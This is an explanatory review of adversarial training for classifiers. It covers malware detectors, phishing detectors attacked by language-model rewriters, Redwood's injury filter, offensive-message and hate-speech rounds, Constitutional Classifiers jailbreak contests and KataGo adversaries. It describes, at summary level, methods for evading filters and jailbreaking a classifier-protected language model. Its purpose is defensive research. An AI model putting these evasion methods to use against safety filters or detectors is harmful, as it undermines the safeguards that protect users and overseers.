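Retraining on all past data raised accuracy on unaltered apps by one or two points with static features but lowered it by 9 to 14 points with dynamic ones. The paper suggests that outdated examples may dilute what a classifier learns about recent apps. That can't be the whole explanation, because with dynamic features, classifiers trained on only the last three years of data also did worse than classifiers that were never updated.

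Attack success rose in all four settings, although the paper's text says that cumulative retraining reduced it. The rise isn't too surprising, because the archive contained real malware from earlier years but none of the altered examples, so the classifiers could not learn from these attacks. Still, with static features, attacks succeeded less often against classifiers trained on all past data than against those trained on the last three years, so the older apps may have helped somewhat.

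Retraining looks better on another measure, the share of altered apps that classifiers still judged correctly. With static features, this share rose from 49.8% to 56.3% on the emulator and from 59.6% to 61.5% on phones. But if a classifier is right 80.7% of the time and an attack reverses 22.2% of those correct verdicts, it should still be right at least 62.8% of the time, not the reported 49.8%. The figures summarise many classifiers and pairs of years, which may explain the mismatch, but small differences in the table are weak evidence.

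The relationship with time is clearer. When classifiers weren't updated, their accuracy under attack tended to fall further below its same-year level as more years separated the training apps from the test apps. This held for both kinds of features, on phones and the emulator. An old classifier may therefore be easier to evade as well as less accurate, although the researchers don't claim that drift causes the extra vulnerability.

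The attacks were also fairly weak. The researchers designed them against the stand-in model rather than the classifiers under test, and could change each system-call count by at most one. The low success rates against classifiers that used dynamic features therefore don't show that those classifiers are robust. On the other hand, the researchers altered lists of features and never built the corresponding apps, some of which might not have worked.

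The ordinary drift in these data may be partly adversarial, since malware authors were trying to evade real detectors throughout those years and some of their changes are presumably in the record. The study separates its simulated evasion from all other changes, which is easier than separating the changes real attackers made because of filters from those they would have made anyway.

### Isolating families and updating quickly

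Kantchelian and colleagues proposed that developers train a separate classifier for each family of attacks and combine the results. Each classifier can learn to distinguish its family either from everything else or only from harmless examples. If developers use a single classifier instead, a campaign that floods the archive with one kind of malware may change how it treats all the others. Separate classifiers let developers update only the one for the family that changed, which should also reduce forgetting.

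This helps less with a new malware family, which has no classifier yet. According to the 2026 Android study, Chow and colleagues (2023) attributed declining performance on Android malware both to new families and to changes within existing ones.

The value of testing on a held-out malware family also depends on how well the family labels match real differences. Li, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*, found that different families in a standard Microsoft dataset were very similar, which makes holding one out too easy a test. They regrouped the malware by code structure to make the test harder.

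Kantchelian and colleagues also argued that a detector should respond quickly to newly labelled attacks. Developers normally accept some errors on training data, because a model that fits every example perfectly may do worse on new ones. But an attacker who finds one program that gets through can keep sending it. The researchers proposed combining the learned model with a blacklist and a whitelist, so that the detector classifies important known examples correctly even when the model alone would not. A blacklist of exact copies won't catch a slightly altered program, though, and if a listed example is mislabelled, the detector will keep misclassifying it.

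Quick updates require analysts to label new attacks, which takes time. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) reduced the number of updates for a blog-spam filter by combining several classifiers and retraining only when their performance seemed to be declining. Li, Iyengar and colleagues instead tried to learn more from each label. Their method looks for features that old and new malware share, so the old examples remain useful when there are few new ones. On Windows malware from 2024, it needed 200 labelled samples a month to match the accuracy from labelling three quarters of the month's malware, about 1,000 to 1,200 samples. Ordinary continued training of the existing model needed 500 samples a month to reach the same accuracy.

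## Phishing detectors trained against language-model attackers

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or money. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, can rewrite a whole email while keeping its meaning. Developers can use one to produce a much wider range of attacks than the earlier simulated spammers could, without waiting for real attackers to send them.

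### How MultiPhishGuard works

*MultiPhishGuard* (Xue, Spero and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector from five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each with different instructions. One copy reads the text of an email, one examines its links, and one checks the headers for signs of a forged sender. These three each give a verdict, a confidence score and reasons. A fourth turns the reasons into a plain explanation for the user. The fifth, called the adversarial agent, writes attacks for training.

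The detector combines the first three opinions into a single score:

y = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Here pᵢ is agent i's estimate of the probability that the email is phishing, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. A separate program sets the weights for each email using features such as the number of links, the sender's reputation and the agents' confidence. The program learns through proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the way it sets the weights. Its reward is the accuracy of the final verdict.

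During training, the adversarial agent rewrites phishing emails to look more ordinary, changing their wording, layout or individual characters. It also makes legitimate emails look slightly suspicious, so the detector can't do well by labeling every odd email as phishing. The detector classifies the rewritten emails, and the agent uses the detector's mistakes to improve its next rewrites.

In an invented example, the text, link and header agents give a phishing email estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. With equal weights the score is 0.7, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. The adversarial agent rewrites the text, and the text agent's estimate drops to 0.2. The score falls to about 0.47, so the email gets through. If training then raises the link agent's weight to 0.6 and lowers the other two to 0.2 each, the score rises to 0.6 and the detector catches the email.

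But suppose the attacker also disguises the link, and the three estimates become 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A weighted average can't exceed its highest input unless some weights are negative, so no choice of non-negative weights will bring this email above 0.5. The training that Xue and colleagues describe changes only the weights, not GPT-4o or its instructions. It can therefore give more weight to the more reliable agents, but it can't teach them to recognise anything new. The spam filter that had no weight for "fr3e" had a similar limitation.

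Xue and colleagues do not mention keeping an archive of earlier rewritten emails or earlier versions of the adversarial agent. The weights could therefore cycle between text and links as the agent alternated between disguising each. Old attackers would be easy to store, because each is GPT-4o with its instructions and the feedback it has received.

### Tests on ordinary phishing

The researchers tested the detector on 979 phishing emails and 3,000 legitimate ones from public collections. They also tested GPT-4o on its own, versions of the detector with one part removed, and RoBERTa, a smaller language model that they trained to classify emails. The error counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

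| Detector | Phishing missed | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2 | 82 |
| No adversarial agent | 12 | 180 |
| Fixed weights | 8 | 174 |
| No link agent | 20 | 340 |
| No header agent | 28 | 175 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6 | 614 |
| RoBERTa | 16 | 154 |

Removing the adversarial agent led to 10 more missed phishing emails and 98 more false alarms, so the agent mostly helped the detector recognise legitimate mail. The rewritten legitimate emails may have contributed more to this than the rewritten phishing emails, but the researchers didn't test the two separately.

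Learning the weights without the adversarial agent gave no better results than fixing them at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The fixed weights may have had a slight advantage, because the researchers chose them after seeing how much each agent contributed. Even so, the system seems to have learned little from ordinary emails alone about how much weight to give each agent.

Xue and colleagues conclude that removing the adversarial agent made the system worse at catching sophisticated phishing. Their numbers only weakly support this, because they come from ordinary phishing emails. They don't report how often the detector caught the agent's rewrites, either those from training or new ones, so the evasion rate for archived attacks can't be compared with the results on other attacks.

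The emails also left little room for improvement. GPT-4o alone caught 973 of the 979 phishing emails, including all 577 that came from a collection of fraud emails from 2007. It may have seen some of the older collections in training, since they had been public for years. The other 402 phishing emails were from 2024, whereas all the legitimate mail was at least 16 years older. A detector could have scored better by using clues to an email's age, as with the spam filters that learned to recognise new messages.

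On the scale of novelty set out earlier, this is at most a test on new messages of familiar kinds. It may not even be that, because Xue and colleagues don't describe separate sets of emails for training the weights and for testing. They didn't hold out any family of attacks, and nobody attacked the finished detector.

### Phishing strategies that evolve

Sato, Ohki and Nishigaki (2025), in *Can We End the Cat-and-Mouse Game?*, simulated a longer contest, in which the attacker's strategies evolved over 30 generations. The defender was a simulated victim instead of a filter. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the attacker's social media messages asking the victim to visit a web page, and also played the victim, rating how likely it was to visit from 1 to 10.

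Each strategy was a short written instruction for composing messages. Each generation had 15 strategies, and the attacker wrote three messages from each strategy, for a total of 1,350 messages over the run. A strategy's chance of becoming a parent was proportional to its fitness, which was 1.4 to the power of its average rating. A strategy rated 7 was about 2.2 times as likely to be chosen as one rated 4.6, compared with 1.5 times if the researchers had used the ratings directly as fitness.

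The three best strategies passed unchanged into the next generation. The model produced nine more by combining pairs of parents, and another three by adapting a parent to a psychological theory drawn at random from a list of 250. This last step was meant to add strategies that the model wouldn't have produced by itself.

In the first experiment, the victim had no knowledge of phishing, and the rating of a typical strategy rose from about 4.6 in the first generation to 7.0 in the last. In two others, the victim had fixed knowledge. One used official British guidance on five signs of a scam, and the other used a list of 16 manipulative techniques from a survey of earlier research. Ratings also rose against these victims, but more slowly. The strategies moved away from the signs in the British guidance towards less obvious forms of persuasion.

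The experiments with fixed knowledge come close to testing a fresh attacker, because the attacker's strategies evolved against a defence that no longer changed. The list of 16 techniques resembles an archive, though it contains summaries rather than attackers. The list made the attacker's task harder, but the strategies still improved as they evolved.

In the final experiment, the victim's knowledge changed too. After each generation, the model read the ten highest-rated messages and revised a list of up to ten warnings. The average rating started high, dropped sharply between generations 2 and 4, and then slowly recovered. It dropped again around generation 17 and rose again from generation 24. Each generation had only 45 messages, so some of this movement could be chance.

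Most of these attacks were new variations on known strategies, which is the second degree of novelty. The three strategies copied from the previous generation reached only the first degree, because they produced new messages from old instructions.

### Whether old strategies came back

Rises and falls like these might mean that old strategies returned once the victim's list of warnings no longer covered them. The list had a fixed maximum length, and the model had instructions to remove anything outdated, so a warning could disappear if the attacker stopped using that trick for a few generations.

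The published record doesn't show whether this happened. Sato and colleagues summarise this experiment's strategies only at generations 2, 16 and 30. Time pressure and praise from other users appear in all three summaries, so the strategies may have used them throughout. The warnings changed between generations 16 and 30. The earlier ones included a deadline of a day or two as an example of false urgency, while the later ones described urgency without a specific deadline. The strategies still used a deadline at generation 30, so this may be a small case of forgetting, but the model's summaries are too imprecise to confirm it.

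The researchers also measured how much the strategies changed in meaning from one generation to the next. The changes grew larger over time, which they interpret as continuous diversification. But this measure can't distinguish new strategies from returning ones. A player who alternates between Rock and Paper makes a large change every time without trying anything new. To detect a return, they would have needed to compare each generation with all earlier ones, or send the first generation's messages to the final victim.

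The warnings changed less and less and became more general. General warnings might work against unfamiliar attacks, but they might also make the victim suspicious of honest messages. The simulation couldn't measure that suspicion because every message was an attack.

It is also unclear how well the strategies would work on people, as Sato and colleagues acknowledge. In one example from the last generation of the first experiment, the attacker praised the victim's recent gadget reviews. The simulation had given the victim no such history, but the model accepted the praise and rated its likelihood of visiting at 7. A person who had never reviewed a gadget would probably have noticed the mistake. Some of the evolved strategies may therefore exploit the simulated victim's tendency to accept what it reads.

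### The same emails in different words

Neither study tested whether a detector trained on one kind of rewriting could handle another. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *SoK*, a survey of phishing written by language models. They took ten existing detectors, five from academic research and five from industry, and tested them as released, with no further training, on data that nobody had reported using to train them.

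One test used 1,600 phishing messages, each rewritten in three ways. The first method mainly replaced words with synonyms, the second followed the rules of MultiPhishGuard's adversarial agent, and the third let a language model rewrite more freely. In another test, six language models wrote phishing emails from the same prompts.

The table gives Matthews correlation coefficients for four of the detectors. This measure accounts for both missed phishing and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.

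| Attack | SecureNet | PhishingV3 | ScamLLM | SpamAssassin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Free rewriting | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Written by DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Written by Gemini | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Written by Claude | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Written by Llama | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
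| Written by Ministral | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Chen and colleagues used the same original messages throughout the rewriting test, so they can attribute the differences in detection to the rewriting method. Three of the four detectors did much worse against free rewriting than against synonyms, while SpamAssassin did better. ScamLLM's score fell almost to zero, although its designers intended it for a different task, recognising malicious requests to a language model.

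Changing the language model that wrote the emails also affected every detector. SecureNet scored 0.64 against both Llama's and Ministral's emails, but only 0.19 against emails that Claude wrote from the same prompts. An archive filled by one or two language models could therefore mislead developers about how a detector would handle the next one.

SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing written by DeepSeek, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8%. But their overall scores on that test were almost identical, at about 0.20, so XGBoost must have flagged a great deal of legitimate mail. Its high catch rate is therefore weak evidence that it can tell phishing from legitimate mail.

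Free rewriting was probably a held-out attack family for most of these detectors, though that depends on their training data. A new language model given the same prompts is closer to a new adversary from a known family. None of the tests used a fresh attacker, since nobody adapted the emails to the detectors, but there were still large drops in performance.

These results give reason to doubt that MultiPhishGuard's training would transfer easily, but they don't show what adversarial training would have achieved, since Chen and colleagues retrained none of the detectors and didn't include MultiPhishGuard. MultiPhishGuard's rules and synonym replacement generally changed the persuasive content less than free rewriting did, so a detector trained on those rules might do poorly on free rewrites. Its attacker and detector are also both GPT-4o, so the attacker may fail to produce the tricks that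 the detector misses. Training the detector on its usual rewrites and testing it on free rewrites by several other models would be one way to find out.

### Clues that stop working

Chen and colleagues compared the freely rewritten messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with those they missed. References to logins or accounts were 36 to 38 percentage points less common in the missed messages, and requests for information were 32 to 39 points less common. Both detectors apparently relied on explicit wording that a rewrite can soften without changing the message's purpose. The researchers point out that this is only a correlation.

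Legitimate mail may also change when language models write it. Chen and colleagues scored emails for 21 pairings of persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority combined with appeals to scarcity. In human writing, phishing scored higher than legitimate mail on every pairing. In text from language models, phishing scored higher on only two pairings and legitimate mail on 12. The models made both kinds of email more persuasive, but for most pairings the increase was larger in legitimate mail.

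A detector trained on an archive of human-written phishing could therefore learn to treat persuasive language as a warning sign just as ordinary business emails start using more of it. Adding more attacks to the archive wouldn't correct this unless the developers also collected recent legitimate mail. However, the human-written and machine-written emails came from different datasets, so other differences between the datasets may explain part of the change.

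Detectors can transfer better if they measure something that rewriting preserves. Chen and colleagues describe work by Nahmias and colleagues, who used language models to identify manipulative tactics in emails and trained a classifier on the models' answers. The classifier trained only on traditional phishing and legitimate emails, but it also worked on phishing that language models had written in a very different style. This is evidence that it can detect a held-out family of attacks, though again not that it can withstand someone trying to evade it.

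*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), on phishing by text message, explains that conventional filters struggle to tell deliberate misspellings and similar-looking letters from harmless variation, especially since the length limit on text messages already leads to irregular spacing. Training on stored misspellings might help a filter catch more attacks but also make it flag more innocent messages. MultiPhishGuard's adversarial agent uses similar-looking letters, but Xue and colleagues report only the agent's overall effect, so their results don't show whether the detector became better at handling such letters.

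## Text classifiers trained on successive rounds of human attack

Developers can also pay people to attack a classifier, retrain it on the attacks that worked, and ask for new attacks. Unlike spammers, paid attackers report every success. Developers can time how long the attackers take to succeed, which measures robustness without relying on stored attacks.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They were interested in situations where a single failure could be catastrophic, but practised on a harmless task. A language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier had to block any proposal that introduced an injury to a person or animal. Injury meant anything at least as bad as a cut or bruise,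 including illness and death.

The classifier gave each proposal a score between 0 and 100%, and blocked it if the score exceeded a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more descriptions of injury, but also more harmless sentences. To find how low the threshold could be set, the researchers asked people to compare filtered with unfiltered story endings. If the filter did no damage, people should prefer the filtered ending half the time. The researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept this share reliably above 48%, which was about 0.2%.

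At that setting, the classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences. This did little damage because the language model could generate another sentence, up to 100 times. A spam filter can't replace a legitimate email that it blocks, so its developers could not use such a strict threshold.

### Three kinds of attack

The baseline classifier trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a proposed fourth. The researchers then added three kinds of attack in turn and kept the earlier ones each time:

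- Manual attacks. Contractors wrote snippets that contained an injury, and could submit one once its score fell below 5%. This added 1,492 snippets.
- Paraphrases. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, reworded the manual attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that the classifier passed. This added 12,514 snippets, but people who checked them found an injury in only 21%.
- Tool-assisted rewrites. Contractors edited existing snippets with the help of software. This added 4,904 snippets.

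The researchers replaced ordinary snippets with an equal number of attacks, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

The rewriting tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that would lower the score most. In one recorded session, 23 minutes of replacements and manual edits lowered the score of a snippet about searching a building for bodies from 67% to 0.2%.

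### Random tests and timed attacks

The researchers tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets from the same source as the ordinary training data. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The baseline classifier missed two of them, and so did the final classifier, which had trained on all three kinds of attack. Training on the attacks hadn't harmed ordinary performance or visibly improved it, but with so few failures, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

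Contractors then attacked the finished classifiers. Each day they worked on a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was, and they clocked in and out. The researchers divided the total time by the number of successful attacks. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, from a smaller experiment that also timed contractors working without the tool.

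| | Baseline classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, with or without the tool. But the tool cancelled most of this benefit, because contractors who had it needed only slightly longer to break the final classifier than contractors without it needed to break the baseline.

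Although these contractors were new attackers, the final classifier had already trained on both of their methods, manual attacks and tool-assisted rewrites. The experiment doesn't show how long people would have needed with a different method.

### What the time to find a failure measures

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the rewrites aimed at each classifier on the others. The tool accepted a rewrite only if it got past the classifier under attack, so the evasion rate against that classifier was 100% by construction. Rewrites aimed at earlier classifiers succeeded less and less often as training added more kinds of attack. Yet contractors could still find a new way past the final classifier in 26 minutes, since a person, unlike a stored attack, can try something else after failing.

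The time an attacker needs to evade a classifier can also distinguish classifiers that score the same on an archive. If two filters both block every stored attack, but an attacker needs ten minutes to get past one and ten hours to get past the other, the second is much harder to evade.

How much protection does doubling the time give? Suppose that an attacker finds failures at a steady rate, one every T minutes on average. The chance of finding at least one within h minutes is then

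1 − e^(−h/T)

With T = 13, the chance is 99% within an hour. With T = 26, it is 90% within an hour and 99% within two. An extra hour of work would hardly matter to a spammer who can send a successful message to millions of people.

The average time can also be misleading if many of the failures are alike. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which measures the cost of attacks on language models in dollars, notes that an attacker may need only one success, and that average cost doesn't distinguish new attacks from minor variants. If an attacker takes an hour to find one evasion and then produces 50 variants at a minute each, the average is about two minutes per success, but an attacker starting from nothing would still need an hour.

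### Worse failures

Most of the contractors' successes were borderline cases. In one, a character sent a text message about snow, a prearranged signal that he had wounded someone. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so hints like this made sense. Two people labelling the same adversarial snippet disagreed 10% of the time, compared with 0.4% for ordinary snippets. A mix-up had also removed the "unsure" option from the test labels, so some doubtful cases counted as injuries.

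The failures seemed to become less serious as classifiers trained on more attacks. One researcher rated the seriousness of ten successful attacks on each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and the ratings tended to fall with more training.

The researchers then used the tool themselves, with different ideas about what might work. After about an hour, one of them got a sentence past the filter that began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with advice about camouflaged ships and specialist pilots. After publication, a similar sentence took about 40 minutes to find and scored 0.10%. Two examples don't give a reliable average, but they show that the contractors had missed a much more serious kind of failure, and that the 26-minute figure depends on who was searching and what they were looking for.

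### What the researchers withdrew

The researchers later said their first public account had been too positive, and they regretted the misleading impression it gave. They had hoped for a classifier with no failures they could find, but theirs still failed on random snippets about as often as before training and still missed obvious injuries.

They did not withdraw the measured times, but they became unsure what had caused the improvement. They suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise the style of the attacks and to flag anything written that way more readily. That would make similar attacks harder without making the classifier any better at recognising injuries in other text. The results from contractors without the tool don't show whether they were right, because the classifier had also trained on manual attacks.

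A later check showed that the classifier had learned little from the rewrites. With a threshold of 50% instead of 0.2%, it would have let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation, although most of them described injuries. The researchers thought the classifier's relatively small size limited what it could learn from a few thousand attacks.

The researchers didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because their own choices might explain the weak results. They had updated the classifier only once while collecting rewrites, and many contractors had used the same simple tactics repeatedly. More frequent updates might have blocked those tactics sooner and forced contractors to find others. They also thought they should have rewarded contractors for finding the most obvious injuries.

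### Offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of attack and retraining on a classifier for offensive messages. They asked online workers to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe. Workers could earn up to five points per session, with two tries at each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the latest one.

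The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each round. They trained each new classifier on all the messages collected so far and the Wikipedia comments used to train the original. The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three.

Part of this fall may have come from the classifier flagging more messages of every kind. In tests on Wikipedia comments, 85% of the comments the original classifier flagged were offensive, compared with 71% for the final classifier. The workers earned nothing for finding harmless messages that the classifier flagged by mistake, so their scores didn't reflect this drop in precision.

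Even with the old messages kept in the archive, retraining apparently made the classifier miss some offensive messages that its predecessor caught, while helping it catch others. Every offensive message from round three had got past the classifier trained on rounds one and two, but the classifier trained on round one alone still caught some of them. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed messages and false alarms, was 32 out of 100.

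Dinan and colleagues then changed the task by showing workers part of a conversation and having them write an offensive reply. When someone said they loved reading, one worker replied that "reading the menu" didn't count. This is an insult only in context, and the classifier judged each message by itself. The workers' average score against the classifier from the end of round three rose from 1.6 to 2.89. The published figures aren't quite consistent, because 77% of messages in this round reportedly got past both classifiers, which would imply a score of about 4.7. By either figure, the workers did much better than in round three.

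This test comes closer than any other in the study to holding out an attack family. The classifier had improved against single messages over three rounds, but that had not prepared it for remarks that depend on context. More training on isolated messages couldn't have helped, just as retraining couldn't help the spam filter that had no weight for "fr3e". The researchers collected 3,000 of the new replies and trained further classifiers on them. The best one scored 66 when given the conversation, while a version given only the reply scored 59.

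### Hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds. The annotators tried to make a hate speech classifier miss hateful text or flag harmless text, so the classifier couldn't do well by flagging more of everything.

The first classifier trained on 11 existing datasets, and each later one also trained on data from all the rounds so far. The researchers repeated some of the new data many times so that the much larger old datasets wouldn't outweigh it. They held back some entries from every round for testing, and about half of these came from annotators whose work did not appear in training. The table gives macro F1 scores, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless text, out of 100.

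| Classifier's training | Round 1 attacks | Round 2 attacks | Round 3 attacks | Round 4 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets only | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Plus round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
| Plus rounds 1–2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Plus rounds 1–3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

Training on round one doubled the classifier's score against attacks from that round, from 45 to 90. The score against round two also improved, but the score against round three fell slightly and the score against round four did not change. Developers who tested only against their archive after round one would have seen a large improvement and missed that the classifier was no better against attacks two or three rounds ahead.

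Adding round two hardly changed the score against round one, but raised the scores against rounds three and four by about 14 points each. In round two, the researchers had given annotators a list of weaknesses known from earlier studies and asked them to make small edits that turned hateful text into harmless text or the reverse. Either the list or the edits might explain why these examples were more useful against later attacks, but the study didn't separate their effects. Heavy repetition of round two's data also helped, as the score against round four was 75 with it and 72 without any repetition.

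A classifier trained on round two alone also scored 75 against round four, but only 81 against round one. In these tests, the older data helped mainly against older attacks, so it is still worth keeping.

The share of new entries that fooled the current classifier was 54.7% in round one, 34.3% in round two, 27.8% in round three and 27.7% in round four. It is unclear whether the classifier stopped improving after round three, because its task may have become harder as annotators gained experience and, in the last two rounds, took inspiration from real hateful websites. The fall after round one may be exaggerated, because from round two onwards half of the entries were edits that annotators made without seeing how the classifier responded, and these may have been less likely to fool it.

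Vidgen and colleagues also tested their classifiers on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short entries based on earlier research and interviews with people from campaign groups and charities. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last, a large gain on examples from outside the archive. But they warn that the test isn't fully independent, because their list of weaknesses for round two was similar to what HateCheck tests.

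A classifier can do worse against new attackers even when they follow the same instructions as earlier ones. In round two, the classifier did well when the same annotators had written both the training and test entries, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on annotators whose work was held out of training. Some annotators also reused a single sentence, changing only the group it attacked, until the researchers banned this. An archive of 10,000 attacks by a few people may therefore contain far fewer than 10,000 different ideas.

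### Twenty rounds

A longer experiment, from 2021, used 20 rounds on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. People wrote examples about a small set of passages, either to fool the current model or without any model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors than models trained on the ordinary ones, on a test that experts put together.

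The adversarial examples were also more varied in vocabulary and sentence structure, and contained fewer accidental clues to the right answer. This supports the idea that many rounds can cover more of a task than a few. But both groups of models were evaluated on the same fixed test, so the results don't show how long a person would have needed to find a new failure in the model from the twentieth round.

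### Counting hours and attempts

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a much larger language model protected by classifiers. The participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that would get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of harmful questions. Nobody succeeded in more than 3,000 hours, by the researchers' estimate.

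When nobody succeeds, the hours spent give only a lower bound on the time needed to find a failure. If successes came at a steady rate of one per 1,000 hours on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours. The result also can't be compared directly with the 26 minutes for the injury classifier, because a universal jailbreak is much harder to achieve than a single bad sentence. Some participants extracted part of the harmful information. The prototype also refused far more requests than the later versions, which makes any filter harder to get past.

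In follow-up tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), participants were asked how long they had spent developing each attack. Self-reported times are less reliable than logged hours, but they give a time for each attack rather than only an overall average.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a language model against both fresh and stored attacks. Forty people attacked the model without knowing which of five settings they faced. The settings differed in how much computing the model did before it answered. The researchers counted how many attempts people needed for each success, then reused the successful prompts at the other settings and measured how often they still worked. A defence that merely blocks old prompts should do well against the reused prompts but not against people, who can adapt.

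## KataGo trained against a series of attackers

When the attacker and the defender are both programs, researchers can measure how much computing each side needs instead of how many hours people spend. They have done this for Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can easily beat this adversary. It gets KataGo to build a group of stones that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use this strategy against KataGo without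 a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways of removing this weakness. Their main experiment alternated for nine rounds between training a defender and training an adversary.

### How an adversary learns to beat KataGo

KataGo chooses each move by exploring possible continuations, counted in visits, and more visits make it stronger. The 97% figure is for 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo already plays well beyond human strength. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of games.

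The researchers train an adversary by having it play a frozen copy of the defender and learn only from its own moves. While choosing a move, the adversary can query the frozen network without limit to predict the defender's reply, but it can't look inside the network. A spammer with a private copy of the filter would be in much the same position.

A new adversary starts by playing a defender with very few visits. Once the adversary wins often enough, usually 75% of games, the defender gets more visits.

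### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The procedure started with a KataGo network from 2022 as defender 0 and the original ring-building adversary as adversary 0. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the defender further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and 82% against itself. Stop when its win rate against that adversary levels off.
2. Train the adversary further against the new defender. Stop when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its computing budget.

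The defender played games against itself to preserve its skill at normal Go. In preliminary tests, defenders often became much weaker at normal Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data. When it supplied 95% or more, they were slower to learn how to beat the adversary.

In each round, the defender played new games against only one adversary. Defender 9, for example, played adversary 8 but not adversaries 0 to 7. However, KataGo trains on a large store of recent games, which still held the games from all the earlier rounds, so defender 9 also learned from games against adversaries 0 to 7. No defender trained against adversary 9. The researchers hadn't planned to keep the old games, but they think it helped.

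The table gives the computation used in each round in GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). The last column gives the largest number of visits each adversary faced in training.

| Round | Defender | Adversary | Most visits faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
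| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

From round 5 to round 8, the adversaries improved so slowly that Tseng and colleagues stopped training them before they had faced a defender that used much search. The researchers weren't sure that training against such weak adversaries taught the defenders anything useful.

### Every adversary against every defender

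The researchers then played every adversary against every defender, giving the defender 4, 16 or 256 visits. They published the results as grids of coloured cells, which show the pattern but not exact numbers.

With 4 visits, defenders remained vulnerable even to adversaries they had trained against. With 16 or more, they usually beat the latest adversary they had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against, but it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play badly by normal standards.

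Each adversary usually beat the defender it had trained against when that defender had 16 visits or fewer, and an adversary that could beat one defender could also beat the earlier ones. Adversary 9 beat every defender in the series, even at 4,096 visits. So both sides made historical progress, with no sign of the cycling seen in rock-paper-scissors.

Adversaries 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders at 16 visits or more, probably because they got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Those defenders are unlikely to have been unusually strong, since adversary 9 succeeded against all of them.

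### New attacks on the final defender

Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries directly against defender 9, skipping the defenders in between. One started from an early version of the original adversary that hadn't yet learned to exploit rings. It still learned to exploit them, while leaving many of its own stones in "atari", where the defender could capture them on the next move. The other started from the finished original adversary. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that this adversary stalls by passing on its first few turns, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish.

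The table compares these two with adversary 9. The last three columns give the attacker's win rate in percent, and a dash means the paper gives no exact figure.

| Attacker | Extra training (GPU-days) | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 1,237 | 81 | 4 | – |
| Stalling | 211 | 91 | 5 | – |
| Adversary 9 | 1,005 | – | 59 | 42 |

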